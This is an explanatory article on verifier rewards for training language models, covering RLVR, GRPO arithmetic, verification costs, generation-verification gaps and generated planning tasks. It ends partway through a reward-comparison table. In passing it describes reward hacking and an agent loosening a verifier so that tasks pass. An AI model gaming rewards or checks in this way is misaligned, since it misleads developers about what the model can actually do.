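# Verifier-based rewards for open-ended language model tasks

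## What a verifier reward is and when checking is cheap

A verifier reward is a numerical score that an automatic check gives to a language model's answer during training. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including any web searches or other tool calls. The *verifier* is the program or model that checks the answer and returns the score, called the *reward*.

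A policy might be given the question "Which river flows through both Vienna and Belgrade?" It writes some reasoning and ends with "the Danube". The verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with a stored correct answer (the *reference answer*) and returns 1. It would return 0 for "the Rhine". This is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. The advantage is that nobody has to write a worked solution for the policy to copy.

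Language model developers first trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then trained the policy against its predictions (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer passes a check and nothing otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The gains were modest at first. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the recipe's 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%.

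Much larger gains followed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1-Zero model learned from rule-based rewards alone. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases, and the model was also rewarded for the format of its response. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had seen *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at the intended task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

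### How GRPO uses the rewards

A reward of 1 is more informative on a hard question than on one the policy nearly always gets right. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate the baseline, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the extra network's estimate with the average reward from several attempts at the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* puts the saving at roughly half the memory and compute.

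For each rollout GRPO computes an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes 8 rollouts and 2 pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two passing rollouts and lowers it for the tokens in the six failing ones, in proportion to the advantages. Two further terms keep the step small. One caps how much a single update can gain from changing a probability, and the other penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model.

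| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most in practice. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation in the denominator. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes all eight advantages zero. The same happens if all eight pass. In both cases, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even though the policy generated eight rollouts and the verifier checked them all.

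Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for pass-or-fail rewards. If *k* of *G* rollouts pass, the update on that prompt is the group's standard deviation, √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, times the difference between the average direction that favours the passing rollouts and the average direction that favours the failing ones. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all rollouts pass or all fail, so those groups produce no update. If each rollout passes with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. At *G* = 8, that is about 10% for a prompt the policy solves a quarter of the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty.

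Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of the prompts would give no signal at a group size of 8, and 17% would still give none at a group size of 64. The usual remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling prompts and discards the unanimous groups until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to *search agents*, language models that answer questions by issuing searches and reading pages. However, generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which replaced the language model with one adjustable probability per prompt, the filter gave the fastest learning but needed 3.5 times as much sampling.

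RLVR and GRPO are separate choices, though people often mention them together. RLVR determines where the reward comes from, while GRPO is one algorithm for updating the model with a reward. *Tulu 3* used verifiable rewards with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a learned reward model.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

All of this requires a verifier that can keep up with the policy. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known account of when that is possible in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from *verification asymmetry*, the difference in effort between checking an answer and producing one. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but moments to check. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, can require visiting hundreds of websites, but a proposed answer is often quick to check against the question's conditions.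 *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted tool calls on such tasks and found the same pattern in most of them. For other tasks, checking and producing an answer take about the same effort, and for some, checking takes longer, as when an essay takes longer to fact-check than to write.

From this Wei derives the "verifier's law": how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. A copy of the essay on the site of LimX Dynamics, a Chinese robotics company, has the title "verifier's rule" instead. Verifiability here means five things:

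1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, and does not only sort them into right and wrong.

Wei concedes that most benchmarks fail the fifth condition, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. Averaging works for measuring a model but helps less with GRPO, which compares rollouts for a single prompt. If eight rollouts all fail but some come closer than others, a pass-or-fail verifier gives eight zeros and no update, while a graded verifier gives different rewards that the model can learn from.

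Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to check than to solve. An answer to a competition maths problem is hard to check from scratch, but trivial to check with the answer key. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but a test suite with good coverage can check it in seconds. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the request is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but obscure players still have to be looked up.

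The law is a conjecture, and Wei's evidence for it is loose. Verifiability has no unit, so "proportional" cannot be taken literally. The main support is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. The sample therefore contains too few hard-to-verify tasks to show how much worse AI would have done on them. The restriction to tasks that are "possible to solve" also matters, because a policy that never succeeds at a task gets no signal from GRPO, however good the verifier.

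Andrej Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that the tasks which progress fastest are those an AI can practise, meaning that it can start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. In April 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, forecast much stronger results on large software engineering (SWE) jobs that are easy to check than elsewhere. This fits the law but does not establish the cause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post suggested that the longest of these jobs go well mainly because they are easy to split up and delegate, and only partly because developers can train on them. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of the limits of current models as because of the nature of the task. If so, verifiability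 changes as models improve, which makes it a poor fixed measure for predicting where they will improve next.

### What a check costs

A task can be "cheap to verify" in two senses. It can have a low *checking cost*, which is the cost of running the verifier on one answer, or a low *authoring cost*, which is the cost of building the verifier, the reference answer or the list of criteria beforehand. Total checking cost grows with the number of rollouts, and total authoring cost grows with the number of different tasks.

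If producing one answer costs *g* and checking it costs *v*, a group of *G* rollouts costs *G*(*g* + *v*). When a rollout costs 10 cents and a check costs 0.1 cents, eight rollouts cost 80.8 cents, of which only 0.8 cents goes to checking. When a check also costs 10 cents, the total is $1.60. The method still works, but the same budget buys about half as many attempts.

*v* matters because training involves so many attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who needed one minute to check each answer would have spent nearly 89,000 hours, or more than forty working years. A string comparison takes almost no time, even at this scale. Some other automatic checks take long enough to slow training. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the expensive graphics processors sat nearly idle while an ordinary processor ran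 the proof checker on each step.

Authoring cost is easier to overlook because it falls before training starts. An answer key makes *v* almost zero, but somebody has to solve every new problem to produce it. For agents that operate websites, authoring cost includes a copy of the site to practise on. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives a one-time price of about $20,000 per copy and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, says one such environment might support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks with 500 rollouts each, $20,000 comes to 20 cents a rollout.

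A rough 2025 estimate on Redwood Research's blog put a long software-engineering rollout at between 10 cents and a dollar, with 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, though one reader replied that the resulting total was too low by a factor of ten or more. On the original figures, the preparation costs about 20 cents per rollout, roughly as much as the cheaper rollouts themselves. Running ten times as many rollouts on the same tasks would reduce that to 2 cents, but using ten times as many sites would not change it.

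### Comparing with an answer or testing conditions

The two costs depend on what the verifier checks. It can compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, or test whether the answer meets the task's stated conditions, called *constraints*. *Tulu 3* used both. Of its 29,946 training prompts, exactly half were maths problems with a reference answer, and the other half were instructions with a small program to test whether the response followed them.

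A verifier can use a reference answer only if someone already knows the answer. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim calls this privileged information and points out that without it, a competition maths problem is almost as hard to check as to solve. Training on questions with known answers is still useful because the aim is a policy that also does well on questions outside the training set. But the developer has to obtain those answers. A smaller problem is that the comparison can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2".

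Checking is harder when many different answers are right. A verifier that accepted only one itinerary for a weekend in Rome would reject many other good ones. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) addresses this problem in image generation, where many pictures can fit one description. Its verifier is a program that finds the shapes in an image and runs one short function per constraint, so it needs no stored correct picture. For "the circle is left of the square", for example, the function compares the average horizontal positions of the two shapes and requires a minimum gap. Any image that meets every constraint gets full credit, and in training, images that come close also get partial credit.

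A constraint check can even accept an answer that nobody has found yet. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair by multiplying takes a split second. Wei's essay gives a more open-ended example, of the kind that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on, which is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can test whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, even if nobody knows the best arrangement.

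In these cases the constraints cover everything that matters, but often they do not. A condition is *necessary* if an answer that fails it must be wrong, and a set of conditions is *sufficient* if an answer that meets them all must be right. Suppose some friends want a restaurant for Friday that is open that evening, costs under €30 a head and serves a vegetarian dish. Each condition is necessary, so a restaurant that is closed on Fridays is ruled out. Together they are not sufficient, because a restaurant can meet all three and have no free table. Adding "has a table for six" fixes that problem but may leave others, such as a dining room up a flight of stairs that one of the friends cannot climb.

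A verifier can be fast, need little compute and never reject a correct answer, while most of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with known solutions. A program checked two models' answers, testing only the format and some basic restrictions on what an entry could be. Every correct answer has to meet these conditions, so every answer the program rejected was wrong. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were wrong for the smaller model and 78% for the larger. The check was deliberately minimal, so the figures are weak evidence about constraint checks in general.

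GRPO does not correct for this. In the group of eight above, both passing answers would get +1.73, and at ZebraLogic's rates about 1.5 of them would be wrong on average. Xu and colleagues therefore train only on the rejected answers and treat passing answers as being of unknown quality. Another option is to check the doubtful answers more carefully. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* derives a rule with two thresholds for doing this. The rule accepts an answer if its score on an initial check is high enough, rejects it if the score is low enough, and sends everything in between to a stronger verifier that uses more resources. The savings depend on how many answers fall between the thresholds.

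## How large the gap between checking and answering is

A model can often recognise a correct answer that it would not have produced on a single try. Researchers measure this *generation-verification gap* by having a model answer the same question several times and then select one of its answers. In the definition that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use, the gap is the difference between two accuracies:

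gap = accuracy when selecting among *n* candidates − accuracy of a single answer

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right on the first try. It then writes eight answers to each question, selects one, and gets 45 right. One definition of the gap is this gain of 15 percentage points. If 60 of the questions had at least one right answer among the eight, the model also missed a right answer on 15 questions. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this shortfall the "generation-verification gap". A better verifier increases the gain and reduces the shortfall, so figures from papers with different definitions are not comparable.

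A system can select an answer without checking it. Shafayat and colleagues count majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer, as a way of selecting, and it beat single answers on three maths test sets. A fair test of a verifier therefore compares its choice with both a majority vote over the same candidates and a single answer.

The gap in accuracy also doesn't measure how much compute checking takes. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared voting with a verifier that writes out its reasoning, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The verifier could select better answers, but when compute was limited, making more attempts and voting worked better. So a gap in accuracy can exist without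 the saving in effort that Wei's essay describes.

### What search agents spend on each

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* measured both effort and accuracy in web search. It used three open models, each as a searcher that looked for the answer to a question and as a verifier that looked for evidence about a proposed answer and returned a confidence score. Both roles had the same search tool but different prompts. One BrowseComp question asks for a 1992 video game and gives clues about other games in its series. Once somebody proposes a game, each clue can be checked with a short lookup.

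The table gives the average number of tool calls for each role and the ratio between them. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

| Benchmark | Model | Calls to search | Calls to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 4.2 |
| BrowseComp | Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 2.9 |
| BrowseComp | K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
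| BrowseComp-ZH | GLM-4.5 | 48.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | Qwen3-2507 | 18.8 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | K2 | 38.2 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.5 | 17.4 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-2507 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| GAIA | K2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 1.1 |

On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 made about four times as many calls when searching for an answer as when checking one. On GAIA, K2 made almost the same number of calls for each. On xbench-DeepSearch, another Chinese search benchmark, the researchers found searching and checking about equally hard and did not use a verifier.

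The search figures are per attempt, and most attempts fail. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 got between 19% and 27% right on a single attempt, depending on how long it had to keep searching. At 75 calls per attempt, that is roughly 280 to 400 calls per correct answer. The search figures may also include some checking, because an agent can guess an answer from memory and then search to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests for this by taking away the agent's tools or removing the documents that support the answer. If agents do work from memory, these figures are too low for answers they do not already know.

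The study then compared using extra calls to generate more answers with using them to check existing ones. GLM-4.5 scored 35.7% with a majority vote over eight attempts per question. Going to 32 attempts took about 560 more calls per question and raised the score to 40.8%. Checking the original eight answers and weighting each vote by the verifier's confidence took only about 100 more calls and raised it to 45%. K2 rose from around 10% to 15.2% with 370 more search calls, or to 18% with 77 checking calls instead.

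These totals imply a smaller gap between checking and answering than the table does. The 24 extra attempts took 560 calls, or about 23 each, while the eight checks took 100 calls, or about 12 each. The ratio is closer to two to one than four to one, probably because the searcher was limited to 50 calls per attempt in this experiment. A single attempt in this set-up scored 16%, so about 20 of the 29 points gained came from voting and about 9 from the verifier.

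With 32 attempts, longer searches and extra checking, GLM-4.5 reached 54%. Newer models score higher. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 91.2% on BrowseComp for Kimi K3, a successor to K2. Selecting among answers could add at most 8.8 points to a system at that level, even with a perfect verifier.

### Narrower checks

A verifier that solves the whole question again saves little effort and can repeat the searcher's mistakes. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, built DeepVerifier to avoid this. It first summarises the record of the search, which averaged 8.2 million tokens in their data. It then compares the summary with a list of typical failures, drawn from 555 errors that annotators found in earlier searches. From this it writes at most three follow-up questions about the weakest points, such as whether a source supports a claim. An agent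 looks up the answers, and a language model then scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

On web questions from GAIA, DeepVerifier caught 71% of the wrong answers. An agent that could search but had no follow-up questions caught 48%, and often solved the whole task again. A language model that judged without searching caught 14%. However, 25% of the answers that DeepVerifier rejected were correct, compared with 13% for the agent and none for the model without search.

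These mistaken rejections matter because the agent tries again after each one, using the verifier's feedback. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on GAIA rose from about 52% to 60.1% after four rounds, then slipped to about 59% by the tenth. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%. Early retries fixed many wrong answers. In later rounds, fewer wrong answers remained that the agent could fix, but the verifier still rejected some correct ones, and the agent replaced them with wrong ones.

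In *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses among finished answers by splitting the question into conditions, looking for evidence on each, and picking the answer with the largest share of supported conditions. With four attempts per question, this raised GPT-5-mini's average on four search benchmarks from 59.2% to 67.4%. Picking the answer in which the model had stated the most confidence, with no further search, gave 65.8%, which is about four fifths of the gain. A verifier that gave each answer one overall score, as in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, did slightly worse than that, at 64.7%.

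The separate check became more useful with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, FineVerify raised accuracy from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, while majority voting barely improved. With four attempts, FineVerify chose a correct answer 99.2% of the time when at least one attempt was correct. Its overall accuracy was 60.5%, because on nearly all the questions it got wrong, none of the four attempts had found the answer.

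More attempts and better checks often come together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) added them one at a time to an 8-billion-parameter agent. On 200 BrowseComp questions, the agent alone scored 17.3%. Letting it clear its notes and start again when it got stuck raised the score to 23.7%, and having it also verify its own candidate answers raised it to 32.3%. On GAIA, restarting made almost no difference (61.2% to 61.5%), but adding verification raised the score to 69.9%.

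*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) breaks down failures in programming more fully. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 500 programs for each task in the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the researchers used model-written tests to choose among them. An existing selection method found a correct program for 26.3% of the tasks. The best possible method using the same test results would have reached 34.0%, and tests that perfectly separated right from wrong programs would have reached 42.9%. For the remaining 57% of tasks, every program was wrong, so no verifier could have selected a correct one.

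### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Search and programming mix several abilities. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap:

- A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more reliably than "What is the capital of France?" Researchers can score both objectively and trace them to particular training sentences.
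- A *computational* gap is the difference between checking a solution and working it out, as with a sudoku. Scoring is still objective, but the ability seems to come from many scattered training examples.
- An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between preferring good work and producing it. A model may pick a better story over its own without being able to write one as good. There is no objective score.

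Aesthetic gaps are the hardest to measure because there is no objective score. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had two small Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt and select one by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 preferred the selected stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger Qwen3 model. Because GPT-5.2 was the judge, this mainly shows that the small models' preferences partly match those of a larger one. After the smaller Qwen3 model was trained with an earlier copy of itself as the judge, human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

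For facts, the size of the gap depends on where the wrong answers come from. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tested models on 3,610 trivia questions and classed trivia as a task where checking their own answers does not help them. This makes sense if a model that recalls the wrong date also accepts that date when it checks. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on answers proposed by someone else. The models judged correct answers and plausible wrong ones, weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%. A high score on that test does not mean that a model can pick the best of its own answers.

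### How training affects recall and recognition

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, because it is hard to know how often a model has seen a real one. One was that "Hoibalbali" cures a made-up disease. They fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 (3 to 14 billion parameters) on ten paraphrases of each fact, all written as statements. They then tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

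All the models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them. For part of the training, they judged answers with accuracy well above chance but almost never produced the right answer. More training usually closed this gap, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

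When the models next trained on unrelated facts, their recall of the invented facts collapsed. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In a separate test, the answer was changed in every training sentence. The models began to give the new answer, but when they had to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training text didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real-world updates often leave this out too. A verifier that works from memory could therefore reward an outdated answer. Looking the fact up might prevent this, though the study did not test retrieval.

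Commercial models have similar gaps on less widely covered facts. GPT 5.4 answered correctly half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. At those rates, given one correct and one wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. It also had trouble with facts that change. When a question paired a chart position with the wrong song, GPT 5.4 was less likely to reject the pairing if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

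These real-world tests support the laboratory results, but we cannot tell from them how often each fact appeared in training. The invented facts were short, explicit sentences that the models learned after their main training, so the timing may be different for facts scattered across ordinary web pages.

### Difficulty and the strength of the two models

Some search agents, including the one in *Bathys* (2026), can retry and return the first answer that passes their own check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, calculate how much this rule can gain. With enough attempts, accuracy approaches the verifier's *precision*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts a fraction *t* of the correct answers and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Then

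gain = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) − *p*

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what affects each kind of error by having 15 models solve 4,444 maths, knowledge and reasoning problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers.

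The strength of the model that wrote the answer mostly affected how often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models are more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

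Suppose the weaker model is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 70%, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from either. Under the formula and the rejection rates above, checking would raise the weaker model's accuracy to 55% but the stronger one's only to 72%. If the stronger model's mistakes were as easy to spot as the weaker one's, its accuracy would reach 87%.

Zhou and colleagues found that filtering answers with a verifier narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger models. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points below after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. On the full sets of problems, filtering in most cases closed 30% to 50% of the gap.

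Problem difficulty mostly affected false negatives. Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the proposed one, so on hard problems they may reject a correct answer because their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on their hard problems.

A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On very easy and very hard problems, GPT-4o was little better as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

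Lu and colleagues also found that, across 37 models and nine tasks, gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check while they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is bad at checking, or that it already checked its work while answering.

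This may also explain why studies disagree about how the gap changes with scale. *Mind the Gap* found that the gap, relative to the room for improvement, grew with pretraining compute, but it tested older models. Later training can change the gap as well. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its own solutions also made it better at solving problems, but training it to solve problems did not correspondingly improve its checking.

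In search tasks, the gap also depends on the quality of the tools. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* tested agents that used a second model to read web pages. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini replaced K2 as the reader, GLM-4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 19% to 12%, with a similar number of tool calls. The paper also found that Tongyi DeepResearch was a good search agent but a poor verifier. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69% when it made 16 attempts per question and GLM-4.5 checked its answers. The gap therefore depends on the combination of task, model and tools, and a developer who changes any of them has to measure it again.

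## Constraints checked by code in planning and tool-use tasks

When a program checks the answer, the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Trip planning suits this approach because a short program can test any plan against the traveller's conditions if a database holds every hotel, restaurant and price. Most of the work is creating the tasks, since each one needs a database, tools for querying it, a written request and a verifier that are all consistent with each other. Since late 2025, several research groups have had language models write most of this material.

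### How DeepSeek generates planning tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's later models, describes an agent that writes such tasks. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a command line and a search tool. The process has six steps:

1. **Fill a database.** The agent receives a category, such as trip planning. It finds data online or generates it, and stores it in the sandbox.
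2. **Write tools.** Each tool is a function. One might list the hotels in a city, and another might return the details of a hotel.
3. **Propose a simple task.** The agent writes the request along with two Python functions, one that produces a solution and one that verifies a solution.
4. **Repair.** If the solution fails verification, the agent rewrites either function until the solution passes.
5. **Raise the difficulty.** The agent makes the task harder, updates both functions, and adds tools if the existing ones are no longer enough.
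6. **Filter.** DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the tasks and kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

The solution function can call the tools and do calculations but cannot read the database directly, so a working solution proves that an agent with the same tools can solve the task. The process produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. These tasks make up about 5% of the 85,000 agent tasks in the report, most of which involve web search or software repair.

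The final filter removes impossible tasks, but also some hard ones. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The filter does not remove tasks whose verifier is too lenient, because those are easy to pass. The repair step can also leave a verifier too lenient, because the agent can loosen it to make the two functions agree.

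### A trip from Hangzhou

The report's example is a request for a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou. Each day needs a city, a hotel, an attraction and two restaurants. Nothing may repeat, and every place must be in that day's city. On the second day, further conditions depend on the price of the hotel in Chinese yuan:

| Hotel price per night | Restaurants | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 800 or more | Both rated at least 4.0, under 350 in total | Under 120 |
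| 500–800 | At least one rated 4.0 or higher | Under 180 |
| 200–500 | At least one rated 3.2 or higher | No limit |

As an invented example, suppose the database has ten cities, each with 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 15 attractions. There are 10 × 15 × 20 × 19 = 57,000 ways to plan one day in a given city, because lunch and dinner must be at different restaurants. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three different cities in order. That gives 720 × 57,000³, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷, possible plans.

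Checking one plan takes very little computation. The verifier looks up the city of each of the 12 places, then six prices and ratings for the second day. It also makes about 40 comparisons, mostly to confirm that places are in the right city and do not repeat.

However, finding a good plan is much easier than the number of possible plans suggests. Only the second day has price conditions, and they involve only one city. A solver can look for a city with a hotel in the cheapest band and a restaurant rated at least 3.2, then fill the other slots with any places it has not used. With direct access to the database, this takes a few filters over the 45 places in a city. A budget for the whole trip would make the task harder, because spending on one day would affect what the traveller could afford on the others.

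Some of the difficulty returns when the agent can reach the data only through tools. The example's tools list the places in a city and return details about a named place, but they can't filter by price or rating. If the lists contain only names, reading everything about one city takes 3 calls for the lists and 45 for the details, so all ten cities would take 480 calls. A sensible agent would make far fewer, but it would still have to decide what to look up and keep track of the results.

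DeepSeek tested four models on 50 of its generated tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had generated them, solved 12% on the first attempt, and GPT-5-Thinking, the best of the four, solved 62%. With four attempts, they solved 26% and 82%. The tasks were therefore hard for the models of the time, although some failures may have come from faults in the tasks.

### Combining the checks into one reward

A verifier that checks many constraints needs a rule for combining the results into one reward. An *all-or-nothing* rule gives 1 if every constraint passes and 0 otherwise. This matches what the user asked for, but becomes very strict as the number of constraints grows. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 84 constraints would meet them all only 18% of the time. A *share-passed* rule rewards the fraction of constraints met. It gives different rewards to failed plans that meet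 different numbers of constraints, but it also gives a high reward to a plan that breaks only one constraint, even if that constraint is essential.

A *gated* rule counts some parts of the score only after others have passed. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) uses one to score agents on ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the business software Odoo. In one easy task, customers need 32 office panels within about a week and the warehouse has 27. Two of the four suppliers deliver too late, and a third is too expensive to meet the required profit margin on its own. The fourth has a minimum order of 11, so the agent has to buy at least 11 panels to cover a shortage of five.

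Each task gets three scores from 0 to 100. *Constraints* is the percentage of required conditions met. *Optimality* measures how close the result is to the best possible one, for example the lowest spending. *Hygiene* covers record-keeping, such as linking each purchase to the customer order it serves. The reward is:

- if every constraint passes: 0.25 × constraints + 0.60 × optimality + 0.15 × hygiene
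- otherwise: 0.25 × constraints

A plan that meets nine of ten constraints gets 0.25 × 90 = 22.5 points, however cheap it is. A plan that meets all ten, with an optimality score of 50 and a hygiene score of 80, gets 25 + 30 + 12 = 67. When the goal is to minimize spending, a plan with an optimality score of 50 costs about 14% more than necessary.

The table shows what would happen if GRPO trained on a group of four plans under each rule. The advantage is in brackets.

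| Plan | All-or-nothing | Share passed | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 constraints | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−1.70) | 12.5 (−1.08) |
| 9 of 10 constraints | 0 (−1.00) | 0.9 (+0.24) | 22.5 (−0.80) |
| All 10, optimality 50, hygiene 80 | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.73) | 67 (+0.47) |
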